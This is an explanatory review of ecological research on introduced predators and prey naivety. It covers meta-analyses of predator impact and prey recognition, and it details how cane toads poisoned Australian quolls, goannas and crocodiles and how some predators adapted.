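Guam, Australia and the Bahamas are well known because introduced predators did severe damage there, so they can't be used to judge how much harm such predators usually do. Several research teams have pooled many studies in meta-analyses to estimate this. Some meta-analyses measure harm, meaning how much prey numbers change when a predator is present, while others measure recognition, meaning how strongly prey react to signs of a predator. The results can differ because prey that recognize a predator may still be eaten.

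### From a field count to an effect size

Suppose researchers remove foxes from four plots of land and leave them on four others. Two years later they count an average of 30 bettongs on the plots without foxes and 20 on the plots with them, and the counts within each group have a standard deviation of 5. A common effect size divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation:

d = (30 − 20) / 5 = 2

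Statisticians call this Hedges' d or Hedges' g, and they reduce it slightly for small samples, here to about 1.7. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Dividing by the standard deviation puts bettongs, ducks and voles on one scale, but the result then depends on how much the plots vary. With a standard deviation of 10, the same ten extra bettongs would give an effect size of only 1, so a predator with twice the effect size of another does not necessarily eat twice as many animals.

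Other analyses use the natural logarithm of a ratio. The fox plots held 20/30 of the bettongs they would otherwise have had, which gives −0.41. This measure needs no standard deviation, so analysts can include experiments with only one plot of each kind. But in such experiments, they cannot tell whether the two plots already differed.

*Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* applies the first method to introduced black rats in Sydney Harbour National Park. The researchers trapped rats intensively on four one-hectare sites and left four others alone. After 18 months they caught about twice as many garden skinks where they had removed the rats, an effect size of 0.92. They compared this with the average effect sizes in an earlier meta-analysis, which were 0.40 to 0.91 for native predators and 1.22 to 3.05 for introduced ones. They concluded that black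 rats affect these skinks much as a native predator would, perhaps because the skinks have long lived with native rats.

Eight sites, four of each kind, are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% interval around 0.92 runs from about −0.5 to 2.4, which includes zero (no effect) and much of the range for introduced predators.

### Do introduced predators reduce prey more?

The averages in the skink study come from a meta-analysis that the ecologist Pälvi Salo and four colleagues published in 2007. They collected 80 field experiments, 45 replicated and 35 unreplicated, in which people had changed the numbers of predatory mammals or birds. Introduced predators had twice the effect of native ones. Salo (2009), in *On lethal and nonlethal impacts of native, alien and intraguild predators*, explains that this result came largely from Australia, where the effects were consistently large. The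 team found no experiments on introduced predators from any other mainland.

Australia's results may stand out partly because of how foxes are controlled there. Many plants in Western Australia naturally contain the poison 1080, so native herbivores tolerate it and managers can bait foxes cheaply over large areas. In a wider set of 113 experiments, Salo found effects 1.6 times larger where researchers could show they had changed predator numbers. If baiting cleared foxes more thoroughly than other methods cleared predators elsewhere, the Australian effects would look larger for that reason alone.

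The wider set also suggests that removal experiments can understate the harm native predators do. Removing several native species helped the prey, but removing only one did not clearly help, presumably because the remaining predators ate many of the animals it would have eaten. Removing a single introduced predator, however, had a large effect. The results of these experiments therefore depend on how replaceable a predator is as well as how many animals it kills.

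In *Origin matters*, Paolucci, MacIsaac and Ricciardi (2013) looked well beyond Australia, pooling 62 studies of predators and plant-eaters on land, in fresh water and in the sea. Measured as the logarithm of the ratio, the effect of introduced consumers was 2.4 times that of native ones. On continents, introduced consumers reduced the species they ate by an average of roughly 59%, and native consumers by roughly 27%. Islands fared no worse than continents, which is surprising given how many extinctions have happened on islands.

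When Paolucci and colleagues analysed only experiments, introduced consumers reduced prey by about 64% and native ones by about 41%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Only three of the studies they analysed measured native and introduced consumers in the same system. The other comparisons are between different animals eating different prey in different places, and vertebrates made up 78% of the introduced consumers but only 22% of the native ones. *Origin matters* suggests naivety as the likely reason for the greater harm but does not test it.

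A separate analysis of British vertebrates, *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance*, gives some support to the idea that introduced predators do more harm than native ones, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The introduced predators studied so far probably do more harm on average. A factor of about two is a reasonable summary of the data, but it would be unwise to apply it to any particular predator.

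### Do prey respond to them less?

If naivety explains the large effects in Australia, the mammals there should react weakly to foxes and cats. *Australian native mammals recognize and respond to alien predators* (Banks, Carthey and Bytheway, 2018) pooled 94 responses to predator cues and found that the mammals consistently treated foxes as a threat. Thousands of years with dingoes, which belong to the same family as foxes, may have prepared them. The mammals also responded to cats, but in four of the seven cat studies they took more risks.

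Wallach and colleagues asked the same question worldwide. They included only experiments on free-living mammals under 5 kg that had been born locally and lived in the same area as the predator. The predators had to weigh 1 to 14 kg. That left 26 studies with 134 experiments on 36 prey species. Each experiment compared the animals' reaction to a predator's droppings, urine or body odour with their reaction to a control.

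Small mammals' reactions to predator scent had an average effect size of 0.6 for both introduced and native predators. Both 95% intervals ran from 0.3 to 0.9, so the true averages could differ by about 0.4 in either direction. But small mammals clearly react to the scent of introduced predators, and their reaction was no weaker when the predator had no close native relative. Larger prey reacted more strongly to both kinds of predator, and Wallach and colleagues suggest this is because mid-sized predators hunt them more.

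Foxes allow a more direct comparison, because they are native to some deserts and introduced in others. For *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness*, Wooster, Ramp and colleagues (2024) set out trays of sand mixed with peanut fragments in Australia, Israel and the United States. The longer an animal digs, the harder the next fragment is to find, so a frightened animal should give up sooner and leave more food. The researchers put either fox droppings or a plant-eater's dung beside each tray and filmed the animals that came.

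Small mammals spent more of their time watching for danger beside fox droppings, whether or not foxes were native. In Australia, where foxes had lived at the study sites for just over a century, the animals also made shorter visits, while in Israel and the United States they stayed longer. Fox scent did not change how much they ate on any continent, even where foxes are native, so food intake is weak evidence either way. Wooster and colleagues saw animals carrying peanuts away, presumably to eat or store them somewhere safer, which would have hidden an effect.

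They then combined their results with earlier work on fox scent, for a total of 80 experiments on 27 species, and again found no clear difference between native and introduced foxes. The earlier experiments came from Wallach and colleagues' dataset, so this agreement partly reflects shared data.

The evidence from water suggests the opposite. In *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*, Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020) pooled 40 studies of many kinds of animal and found that prey were naive toward introduced predators in the sea and in fresh water but not on land. This supports Cox and Lima's expectation about fresh water but contradicts their expectation that marine prey would seldom be naive. It also fits most of the lionfish experiments.

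*Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* reports a similar gap in marine snails and bivalves, many of which develop defences such as thicker shells when they detect a predator. The average effect size was 1.01 for native predators and 0.25 for introduced ones, and the intervals do not overlap. However, researchers tested only six prey species with introduced predators, compared with 24 with native predators, so some of the gap may reflect which species they chose.

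The meta-analyses therefore agree more than their titles suggest. None finds that land animals in general fail to recognise introduced predators. They disagree about whether unfamiliar kinds of predator are harder to recognise, and about how quickly naivety fades. Anton and colleagues found that prey were most naive toward predators with no native relative in the same genus, whereas Wallach and colleagues found no effect of relatedness in small mammals.

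### Two hundred generations, or hardly any?

Anton and colleagues estimate that prey need around 200 generations with an introduced predator before they defend themselves against it. That would take 200 years for a mouse that breeds once a year, but 4,000 years for a seabird with a generation time of 20 years, far too long to protect the seabird from a new predator.

An average across such different animals is hard to apply to any one of them. It also comes from comparing species at different stages of an invasion, since nobody has followed a population for 200 generations. Short-lived species go through many generations soon after a predator arrives, so an apparent effect of time could partly reflect differences between short-lived and long-lived animals.

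Wallach and colleagues found that prey wariness did not change with the number of generations, or years, since the predator arrived. All the introduced predators they studied had lived with the prey for less than 200 years. If small mammals needed 200 generations to become as wary of introduced predators as of native ones, many of these populations should still have been less wary of the introduced ones. On average they were not, which is good evidence against applying the 200-generation figure to small mammals.

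It is weaker evidence that time makes no difference. The 95% interval for the change in effect size runs from −0.008 to +0.014 per generation. At the upper end, wariness would rise by 0.7 over 50 generations, more than the average response. The data are too scattered to exclude a substantial change, and they are little help in judging the first few years, when most of the learning may happen.

Much of the disagreement comes from which prey the studies included. Anton and colleagues combined prey that had lived with the predator and prey that had not, while Wallach and colleagues deliberately left out the inexperienced prey. Wallach and colleagues' approach is better for a conservationist who wants to know whether wild mice now recognise the local cats, but it omits the prey that matter to someone worried about a predator reaching a new island.

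Wallach and colleagues point out that inexperienced animals can be naive toward native predators too. North American moose that had lived without wolves and brown bears for decades reacted less to these predators' sounds and smells, and were easier to kill when the predators first returned. Naivety seems to depend on the prey's experience, which is often but not always determined by whether the predator is native.

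### The species nobody can test

Experienced prey are also survivors, which creates a survivorship bias that sampling more living animals does not remove. If ten species met the first foxes to reach a district and the four that did not recognise foxes died out, a researcher arriving a century later would find that all the remaining species recognise foxes. The same can happen within a species if the least wary individuals or populations disappear first.

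Wooster and colleagues think it likely that species that failed to recognise foxes died out, leaving those that did recognise them. Wallach and colleagues say that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions but that nobody can now test this. Threatened species might provide some evidence, since they may also be heading for extinction, but only one study of a threatened species met Wallach and colleagues' criteria. In that study, bilbies responded to the scent of cats about as strongly as more common mammals do. Banks and colleagues had too few threatened species to conclude much more.

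Survivorship bias also affects the estimates of harm, but there it makes introduced predators look less harmful than they are. The experiments that Salo's team pooled measure how much predators suppress the prey populations that remain. They leave out populations that predators have already eliminated, because an extinct mammal cannot recover when foxes are removed from a plot.

A short naive phase after a predator arrives would reconcile most of these findings, but it would not explain why the harm persists. The Australian removal experiments took place long after foxes and cats arrived, and the predators still had large effects on mammals that seem to have recognised them by then. If naivety still adds to the harm in Australia, it must mostly be because the mammals respond badly or ineffectively.

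### A wary animal may still be caught

Almost none of this research tests that possibility. A fox dropping beside a tray shows only that a fox has passed, so looking up more often is a sensible reaction. When a live fox appears, the animal has to choose whether to freeze, run or hide, and then do so well enough to survive. An animal that freezes near a predator that hunts by scent has recognised the danger but chosen a poor defence, which is level 2 naivety. In a meta-analysis of wariness, freezing could still count as a strong response.

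The risk-taking around cats in Banks and colleagues' data may be another case of level 2 naivety, or it may be reasonable, since some animals approach a predator to inspect it. Banks and colleagues conclude that simple failure to recognise predators does not explain the continuing harm in Australia, and that researchers urgently need to study whether prey respond appropriately.

Level 3 naivety is even harder to detect from behaviour, because the prey responds appropriately but is still killed. Twining and colleagues describe how island foxes in California changed their active hours soon after golden eagles colonised their islands, but the eagles continued to reduce the foxes' numbers. A test that recorded only whether the foxes had responded would have classed them as well defended.

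Wallach and colleagues go beyond their data in suggesting that conservationists might stop distinguishing native from introduced predators. They argue that decades of research have found no mechanism that would make introduced predators a special threat. But they concede that they did not test how much harm introduced predators do, and they tested only one part of the proposed mechanism. To test the rest, researchers would need to record how often encounters with live predators end in a kill. For foxes, they could compare these rates for similar-sized prey in Australia and Israel, in places with similar cover.

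### Other reasons for greater harm

Introduced predators could also do more harm simply because there are more of them. Ten cats that each kill 20 animals a year kill as many as five cats that each kill 40. A removal experiment would find the same loss in both cases, though the prey in the second are much easier to catch. Neither Salo nor Paolucci and colleagues divided the harm by the number of predators, so their effect sizes cannot distinguish these cases.

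*Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* lists high predator densities and poor prey defences as the main reasons for prey declines and failed reintroductions. An introduced predator may have left behind its parasites, competitors and larger enemies. In the Finnish archipelago, Salo radio-tracked introduced American mink and found that females swam less between islands when white-tailed sea eagles were common nearby. She suggests that the eagles, which had been returning to the area, might reduce the harm mink do to birds and frogs. This reduction would not require the prey to become less naive.

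Abundant alternative prey can have a similar effect, as it did on Guam. People brought cats to Macquarie Island, south of New Zealand, soon after discovering it in 1810, and the island's parakeet survived alongside the cats for decades. People then introduced the weka, a large predatory rail, in 1872 and rabbits in 1879. With rabbits to eat, both predators increased markedly, and the parakeet was extinct by 1890. Naivety may well have made the parakeets easy to catch throughout, but it cannot explain why they died out when they did.

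Some introduced predators may also be better at feeding. Faria, Cuthbert and colleagues (2025), in *Non-native species have higher consumption rates than their native counterparts*, pooled experiments that offered the same food to an introduced species and a comparable native one. Such experiments usually fit a curve to the number of items eaten:

items eaten per day = aN / (1 + ahN)

Here N is the density of the food, a is the attack rate (how much space the animal effectively clears in a day), and h is the time it needs to catch, eat and digest one item. When food is scarce, the animal eats about aN items a day. When food is plentiful, it can eat at most 1/h items a day.

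Faria and colleagues found that this maximum feeding rate was on average 70% higher for the introduced species. A higher maximum can help an introduced predator multiply while prey are common. The attack rate matters more when few prey are left. It also tended to be higher for introduced species, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

A higher feeding rate could result from naivety, because handling time (h) includes the time needed to catch the prey. But the difference was largest for plant-eaters and molluscs, much of whose food cannot run away, so poor escape behaviour is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An earlier study of fish found that whether a species was introduced made little difference to its feeding rate, though the study did not match each species with a native counterpart.

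An appetite for unfamiliar food would be a simpler advantage for an introduced predator. In *Deadly intentions*, Bytheway, Price and Banks (2016) put out the scent of long-nosed bandicoots where wild foxes had no experience of them. The foxes investigated it more than the scent of black rats, which their ancestors had long hunted. A fox loses little by sniffing at a strange smell, whereas a bandicoot can lose a lot by fleeing needlessly. An introduced predator can therefore have an advantage at first even if predator and prey are unfamiliar with each other.

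Finally, the comparison may be biased by which predators people study. Removal experiments never include predators that failed to establish after being introduced, and people seldom pay to remove a predator that seems harmless. Paolucci and colleagues reply that ecologists also choose native predators they suspect of having strong effects, so the bias should be similar on both sides. That is plausible for some research, but failed introductions have no native equivalent, because every native predator is by definition established. A fairer comparison would start with a list of every predator introduced to a region, including those that failed to establish and those that nobody reports as a problem, and measure the harm done by a random sample of them.

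## Why did cane toads poison so many Australian predators?

The cane toad, *Rhinella marina*, harms naive animals when they eat it, unlike foxes and lionfish, which prey on them. Supporters of biological control released this large toad, native to Central and South America, in Queensland's sugar cane fields in 1935 to control beetles. It failed, but spread west across the tropical north and more slowly south along the coast. It now occupies more than 1.2 million square kilometres.

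Australia has many native frogs but no native toads. Before cane toads arrived, a predator lost a meal whenever it refused a frog, and the frogs it ate almost never killed it. The same logic that governs fleeing therefore favors attacking nearly anything that looks like a frog. That policy is disastrous when the prey is a toad, unless the predator can withstand the poison. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* reports that most Australian predators die within minutes of trying to eat a toad.

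### How the poison stops the heart

A threatened cane toad oozes poison from large glands behind its head. The main ingredients are bufadienolides, which block a protein called the sodium–potassium pump. Animal cells use this pump to push sodium out and bring potassium in, and heart cells need the resulting imbalance to beat regularly. When enough pumps stop, sodium and calcium build up inside the cell. Too much calcium makes the heart muscle contract out of rhythm, and the heart can stop.

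The poison works only if it fits into the pump. *Molecular Screening for Potential Resistance to Toxic Invasive Prey* (Tobe, Izawa and Inoue-Murayama, 2026) reviews studies of the pump with a similar poison, ouabain, bound in a cavity that opens on the cell's outer surface. A short loop of the protein lies near the mouth of the cavity. Changing one or two of the loop's amino acids, especially those at positions 111 and 122, can make the poison bind much less tightly.

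Many kinds of animal have evolved such changes independently. *Widespread convergence in toxin resistance by predictable molecular evolution* (Ujvari, Casewell and colleagues, 2015) found that resistance in every group studied came from replacing two of the 12 amino acids in this part of the pump. Horned frogs, which eat toads, have a change at position 121 that also gives resistance, according to *Constraints on the evolution of toxin-resistant Na,K-ATPases*.

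### How goannas lost their resistance

These small changes can greatly reduce resistance to toad poison in monitor lizards, which Australians call goannas. In *Isolation breeds naivety*, Ujvari, Mun and colleagues (2013) found an identical version of the loop in four Asian and three African species, whose ancestors evolved alongside toads. All 11 Australian species they examined shared a different version, with three of the 12 amino acids changed. They put each version into human kidney cells and exposed the cells to bufalin, a toad poison. Cells with the Australian version were about 3,000 times less resistant. The experiment tested the pump rather than a living lizard, but the difference probably explains much of the Australian species' vulnerability.

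The goannas' distant ancestors had encountered toads. Discover magazine reports that the first goannas to reach Australia were probably resistant, and that their descendants lost the resistance at some point in the past 15 to 25 million years. Other reptiles also lost their resistance after they stopped eating toads.

Losing resistance may have been an advantage for goannas. Tobe and colleagues describe frogs with two copies of the pump gene, one resistant and one not. Two of the differences between the copies provide most of the resistance, while ten others make up for the damage that resistance does to the pump's normal work. If resistance did similar damage in goannas, natural selection would have removed it once there were no toads to eat.

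Most animals elsewhere may lack resistance too. Tobe and colleagues found pump sequences for 96 of the 185 native land vertebrates on two neighbouring Japanese islands, Ishigaki and Iriomote. Most had the ordinary amino acids at both key positions, including 22 of the 23 endangered species they checked. One of these is the Iriomote cat, which often eats frogs. Cane toads already live on Ishigaki, and people have caught 11 on Iriomote since 2000. The researchers warn that they cannot tell from the sequence alone whether an animal would die, because its behaviour and other parts of its physiology also matter.

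### Quolls in two gorges

Northern quolls were already declining in parts of the Northern Territory before the toads came, perhaps because of fire, cats or disease. To separate the toads' effect from these, researchers need counts from before the toads arrived. For *Impacts of invasive cane toads on an Endangered marsupial predator*, Doody, McHenry and colleagues (2021) set up cameras in two gorges 17 km apart in the Kimberley, in north-western Australia, two years before toads reached them. They put the cameras in the same places each year for five years and told individual quolls apart by their spots.

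| Season | Emma Gorge: quolls identified | Emma Gorge: toad detections | El Questro Gorge: quolls identified | El Questro Gorge: toad detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 2011–12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2012–13 | 0 | 9 | 16 | 3 |
| 2013–14 | 0 | 870 | 0 | 3 |
| 2014–15 | 0 | 730 | 1 | 126 |

The cameras first recorded toads at Emma Gorge in July 2012 and at El Questro Gorge in January 2013, near the end of that season's recording. One El Questro camera had taken 49 pictures of at least 16 different quolls in about six months. It took its last quoll picture five days before its first toad picture. At the earlier rate, it would have taken more than 20 more quoll pictures in the three months it kept running, but it took none.

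Toads had probably been in the gorge for some time without being photographed, since a single toad could not have poisoned 16 quolls, or any quolls before it arrived. At night the cameras responded to heat, and a toad gives off very little.

No fires coincided with the losses. Cats and dingoes were rare in the pictures, and both were present before and after the toads came. The scaly-tailed possum, which eats mainly plants, stayed as common as before in Emma Gorge, so whatever removed the quolls did not harm every mammal. Doody and colleagues could not rule out disease, but it would have had to strike the two gorges about six months apart, each time just as the toads appeared.

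Indigo (2020), in *Safeguarding the northern quoll*, saw the same outcome in a field experiment at several sites elsewhere in the Kimberley. Quolls died out after toads arrived, whether or not she had put out baits to teach them to avoid toads.

### Goannas and crocodiles

The losses among goannas were about as severe. Doody, Green and colleagues (2009) surveyed two sites every year from 2001 to 2007, before and after toads arrived (*Population-level declines in Australian predators caused by an invasive species*). Yellow-spotted monitors declined by 83 to 96%, and two species of water monitor by 71 to 97%. Doody, Rhind and colleagues repeated the surveys 12 years after the toads' arrival and found that none of the three species had recovered (*Chronic effects of an invasive species on an animal community*). They searched 630 km of river and did not find two of the three species.

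The evidence on freshwater crocodiles is more varied. Letnic, Dempster and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect adaptation by freshwater crocodiles to the invasion of a toxic prey*, followed seven waterholes on the Victoria River between 2005 and 2019. Toads moved up the river, reaching the waterholes in different years. The researchers found no dead crocodiles at any waterhole before the toads arrived. Afterwards, they found some at all seven, and the number of live crocodiles fell at each. As with the foxes in New South Wales, this timing makes a general cause such as drought unlikely.

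At six of the seven waterholes, however, the researchers had done only one survey before the toads arrived. They found no dead crocodiles in the nine surveys done before then, but found at least one in 29 of the 81 later surveys. If carcasses had been equally common throughout, the chance of finding none in the nine early surveys would have been about 2%, assuming the surveys were independent.

Letnic and colleagues cut open 71 of the dead crocodiles and found toad remains in 44. Most of the others had empty stomachs, perhaps because they had vomited or taken in poison without swallowing the toad. Deaths peaked two years after toads arrived. The number of live crocodiles levelled off after four or five years, with no sign of recovery up to 14 years after the invasion. But these crocodiles breed slowly, and the researchers calculate that numbers would have risen by only 11 to 21% in that time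 even if toads had stopped killing them. Night counts by spotlight could easily miss such a small rise.

Elsewhere, Doody and colleagues found dead crocodiles with toads in their stomachs but no clear decline in the population. *Impact of a toxic invasive species on freshwater crocodile (Crocodylus johnstoni) populations* reports that average density in three upstream creek systems fell from 3.0 to 1.1 crocodiles per kilometre, though density did not change at one site. *Taking the bait* suggests that food supply, climate and the mix of crocodile sizes may explain why some populations suffer more than others.

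### Why the first meal is often fatal

A young toad contains much less poison than an adult. A predator that eats a small toad may only become ill and may then avoid toads for some time, but one that swallows a large toad usually dies before it can learn to avoid them.

On the Victoria River, Letnic and colleagues saw live crocodiles with toads in their jaws. These crocodiles averaged 100 cm in length, and their toads averaged 88 mm. Dead crocodiles with toads in their stomachs averaged 153 cm, and their toads 103 mm. Only three of the 34 toads measured from stomachs were shorter than 90 mm, which is roughly adult size. Small crocodiles have trouble swallowing an adult toad whole, but they may tear off a leg, which contains little poison. The researchers may also have missed some deaths among small crocodiles, because their carcasses are harder to find.

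Most cane toads at the invasion front in the tropics are large adults, so the first toad a predator attacks there is likely to kill it. Small toads appear once these adults breed. Suppose every predator attacks the first toad it meets, dies if the toad is large, and otherwise survives and avoids toads from then on. Then 10% of predators survive if 90% of the toads are large, and 70% survive if 30% are large. The total number of toads makes no difference in this example, as long as every predator meets at least one.

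Real predators are less consistent, but Letnic and colleagues found that the time since toads arrived predicted crocodile deaths better than toad density did. This suggests that the danger lies mainly in early encounters, but it does not show whether the surviving crocodiles had learned to avoid toads or had always been less vulnerable.

Toads are also most numerous at the tropical front. In *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021) counted far more toads at recently invaded tropical sites than at older ones. Late in the dry season, toads and yellow-spotted monitors gather around the same shrinking pools, so most of the lizards soon meet a toad.

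### Losses that proved smaller

No native predator has gone extinct because of the toads, and some species that biologists worried about have fared well. Early studies found fewer lace monitors, which are large tree-climbing goannas of eastern Australia, in areas that toads had invaded. Pettit and colleagues compared 21 sites for lace monitors and 24 for yellow-spotted monitors. Some sites had no toads, and others had had them for up to 80 years. Yellow-spotted monitors were scarce at most sites with toads, however long the toads had been there. Lace monitors showed no clear decline when toads arrived. They were less common at sites where toads had been present for an intermediate length of time, but the researchers could not explain why.

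Since the Australian goannas that Ujvari and colleagues tested all had the same version of the pump, the difference probably lies in how the two species live. Lace monitors forage in trees and dry forest, where toads are scarce, and eat fewer frogs. They also have more small mammals to eat. Pettit and colleagues recorded an average of 1.7 small mammals per survey in the east but only 0.14 in the tropics, where cats and fire had already reduced their numbers. The researchers suggest that this shortage makes yellow-spotted monitors more likely to eat toads. These monitors remain common at a few sites with toads and plenty of other food, such as a fish farm and beaches where turtles lay eggs. But they are also common in parts of the north-west that have few small mammals and no toads, so the shortage alone does not harm them much.

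Breeding quickly has not protected the yellow-spotted monitor from cane toads. *Live Fast, Die Young* reports that it matures in under a year and usually lives for three to eight years, while the lace monitor takes four to eight years to mature and often lives for more than 20. Fast breeding may not have helped because a population of short-lived animals depends on a steady supply of young, each of which has to survive its first encounter with a toad.

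Many Australian snakes eat frogs, and toads kill some of these snakes. Yet at one group of sites, the number of common tree snakes rose two to three years after toads arrived, apparently because the goannas that ate the snakes had gone. Other snake species may have fared worse. *Frogs in the spotlight* reports that after 16 years of counts on a tropical floodplain, none of the native frog species counted was less common than at the start.

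### What happened to the predators' own prey

Other prey of the goannas also benefited. At the sites surveyed from 2001, a small lizard called Gilbert's dragon increased by 23 to 26% in the first years, and the survey 12 years after the invasion found that a small lizard had increased by about 500%. Doody, Soanes and colleagues (2015) found in *Invasive toads shift predator-prey densities in animal communities by removing top predators* that the fledging success of crimson finches rose from 55% to 81% as water monitors declined by nearly half. Turtles and crocodiles benefited because fewer yellow-spotted monitors were left to dig up their eggs. Toads may therefore kill adult crocodiles but indirectly protect their eggs, which could be another reason crocodile populations have responded so differently.

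The quolls' prey did not increase. Detections of rock rats fell by 56% in El Questro Gorge and 38% in Emma Gorge, and detections of the Ningbing false antechinus, a small marsupial, fell by 81% in Emma Gorge. The antechinus may have eaten toads, but rock rats ignored toads in laboratory tests. Another predator, such as a python, may have become more common, or these declines may be part of the wider loss of small mammals in the Kimberley. If so, toads were not the only pressure on animals in the gorges. However, a gradual regional decline would hardly explain why the quolls vanished within months.

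Cats may also have benefited. Doody reports in *Invasional meltdown-under?* that two species of goanna declined by 97 to 99% at three Kimberley sites after toads invaded. Cat detections from cameras and track counts rose more than tenfold within five years of the yellow-spotted monitor's disappearance. Cats and yellow-spotted monitors hunt similar prey, so the loss of the lizards may have left more food for the cats. Doody acknowledges that some unknown factor could have caused the increase.

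## How have Australian predators learned and evolved to cope with cane toads?

A predator that survives its first cane toad may refuse the next one. Many animals avoid a food for weeks or months after it has made them ill, a response psychologists call conditioned taste aversion. In Australian Geographic's *Native fish have outsmarted cane toads*, the biologist Rick Shine explains that goannas and quolls are big enough to attack a large adult toad, so they are more likely to die than to learn to avoid toads.

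Small predators are more likely to cope because they mostly attack tadpoles and young toads. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist* (Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine, 2020) cites experiments in which frogs, fish, skinks and mammals learned to avoid toads. The mammals included the common planigale, a mouse-sized marsupial carnivore. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports that fish from waters with toads are better at learning to avoid them than fish from waters without toads. The ability to learn may have evolved too, although these fish might also learn faster because they had already met toad tadpoles.

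Other predators eat toads without swallowing much poison. Black kites flip a toad over and eat its innards, which keeps them away from the glands behind its head. The rakali also eats only the harmless organs. These animals have gained a new food that can only harm most predators.

### Do goannas learn, or do only the cautious ones survive?

Pettit and his co-authors offered wild goannas a leg from a road-killed toad, along with harmless food such as chicken, at 41 sites across northern and eastern Australia. Almost all the lizards that ate anything took the harmless food. At sites without toads, 60% also ate the toad leg, but none did at sites with toads, whether the toads had lived there for five or six years or for 80.

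Learning would produce this pattern, but so would the death of every lizard willing to eat a toad. About 40% of the lizards at toad-free sites refused the leg, though they had presumably never met a toad. If those lizards had kept refusing toads, about 40% of each population should have survived the invasion. But yellow-spotted monitors declined by more than 90%. Many lizards that would have refused one toad must therefore have eaten another later.

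Pettit and colleagues describe earlier trials that fit this explanation. When researchers offered inexperienced goannas a second toad, every yellow-spotted monitor ate it and no lace monitor did. Lace monitors may therefore learn faster, which could be another reason toads have harmed them less.

Goannas have not regained the resistance their ancestors lost. Pettit and colleagues suggest that a lizard that never eats toads gains nothing from resistance, so natural selection does not favour it. But avoidance is not perfect. In an earlier trial, one of ten yellow-spotted monitors from an area with toads ate a toad bait, and Pettit's team photographed another carrying off a dead toad where toads had lived for more than 50 years. Resistance should therefore still save a few goannas, so its absence may mean that the right mutations have not arisen or that they do more harm than good.

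### What changed in black snakes?

The red-bellied black snake feeds mainly on frogs and has little resistance to toad poison. Phillips and Shine, in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator* (2006), collected 12 snakes from areas that toads had occupied for 40 to 60 years and 12 from areas without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its main poison glands removed. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the 12 from toad-free areas also ate the toad, but none of the snakes from toad-occupied areas did.

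Researchers measured snakes' resistance by timing them as they swam around a pool before and after a small dose of poison. Snakes from areas with toads slowed down less, and resistance was higher where toads had been present longer.

Snakes might learn to avoid toads, or become resistant to their poison, during their own lives, so Phillips and Shine tried to produce both changes in snakes that had never met a toad. They fed 16 of these snakes a mouse or an unfamiliar lizard laced with enough toad poison to cut the snake's speed by more than half for over a day. The snakes ate the same kind of prey just as readily afterwards. In another test, they gave 10 of 20 snakes four doses of poison and the other 10 water. A month later, the poisoned snakes were no more resistant than the others.

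Phillips and Shine conclude that the snakes evolved both resistance and avoidance in fewer than 23 generations. The evidence is good but indirect, because it rests on finding no sign that the snakes learn. Snakes may learn to avoid the taste or smell of a toad more easily than that of a poisoned mouse. Toads might also kill the snakes willing to eat them in each generation without making the next generation warier. The steady rise in resistance over time is hard to explain that way, but the researchers could find no such trend in avoidance, since no snake from an area with toads ate one. Raising young snakes from areas with and without toads in captivity would be a more direct test.

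Snakes' body shape seems to have changed as well. Snakes swallow their prey whole, so a smaller head limits the size of the toad they can eat. Longer snakes have smaller heads for their size, so the largest toad they can swallow contains less poison relative to their body weight. Phillips and Shine (2004), in *Adapting to an invasive species*, measured specimens of four snake species collected over more than 80 years. In black snakes and common tree snakes, both vulnerable to toads, heads became smaller and bodies longer as time since the toads' arrival increased. Two species at low risk from toads showed no consistent change. This comparison makes a general cause such as climate less likely, but preserved specimens do not show whether the snakes inherited their shape or developed it because of their diet.

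Phillips and Shine report that the toads also appear to change, becoming smaller and less poisonous the longer they have occupied an area. Some of the reduction in danger may therefore come from changes in the toads rather than in the snakes.

### Do quolls inherit a dislike of toads?

A few northern quoll populations in Queensland have survived alongside toads for decades. In *Get smart* (2017), Kelly and Phillips found that quolls from these areas spent less time investigating a toad than other prey and did not attack it. Quolls from toad-free areas varied in their responses, and many attacked. Because the wild survivors could have learned to avoid toads, the researchers bred quolls in captivity to test whether the avoidance was inherited.

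Researchers bred quolls from Queensland and from a toad-free island in the Northern Territory. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some of the young had two toad-averse parents, some had two naive parents, and some had one of each. All grew up in captivity, so experience of toads could not explain differences in their behaviour. They then offered each young quoll a toad leg with too little poison to harm it.

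The experiment tested 107 young, according to Open Forum's *Speeding natural selection in the name of conservation*. About a third of those with Queensland parents ate the toad leg, compared with 60% of those with Northern Territory parents. Scientific American's *Speeding Up Evolution to Save an Australian Marsupial from Toxic Toads* reports that most young with one parent from each region refused it, which suggests that the aversion may be dominant (one copy of the relevant gene is enough).

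This is more direct evidence of inheritance than the snake experiments. But a third of the young from toad-averse families still ate the leg, and 40% of those from naive families refused it. Inheritance therefore seems to affect how likely a quoll is to eat a toad, without fully determining whether it does.

### Can evolution save a population in time?

Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a declining population recovers because heritable resistance spreads before the population dies out. Suppose toads reach a population of 10,000 quolls, of which 1% avoid toads by inheritance, and kill all the rest. The 100 survivors then increase by 50% a year, so after *t* years there are

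100 × 1.5ᵗ

quolls. The population returns to 10,000 after about 11 years.

A population of 100 with the same share of toad-averse quolls would be left with about one animal and no mate for it. If each quoll has an independent 1% chance of being toad-averse, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 is. Only the larger population is likely to recover, even though both have the same genes in the same proportions.

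The example is simplified. If the aversion comes from one dominant gene, nearly all the first survivors carry a single copy, and about a quarter of their young inherit none and die. With random mating and one generation a year, this would delay the large population's recovery by less than two years. Imperfect avoidance matters more, because a quoll that refuses 90% of the toads it meets has only a 35% chance of surviving ten of them if attacking a toad is always fatal. The example also ignores inbreeding, food shortages, fires, cats and dingoes, any of which could wipe out 100 scattered animals. On the other hand, some naive quolls might survive by learning or by never meeting a toad.

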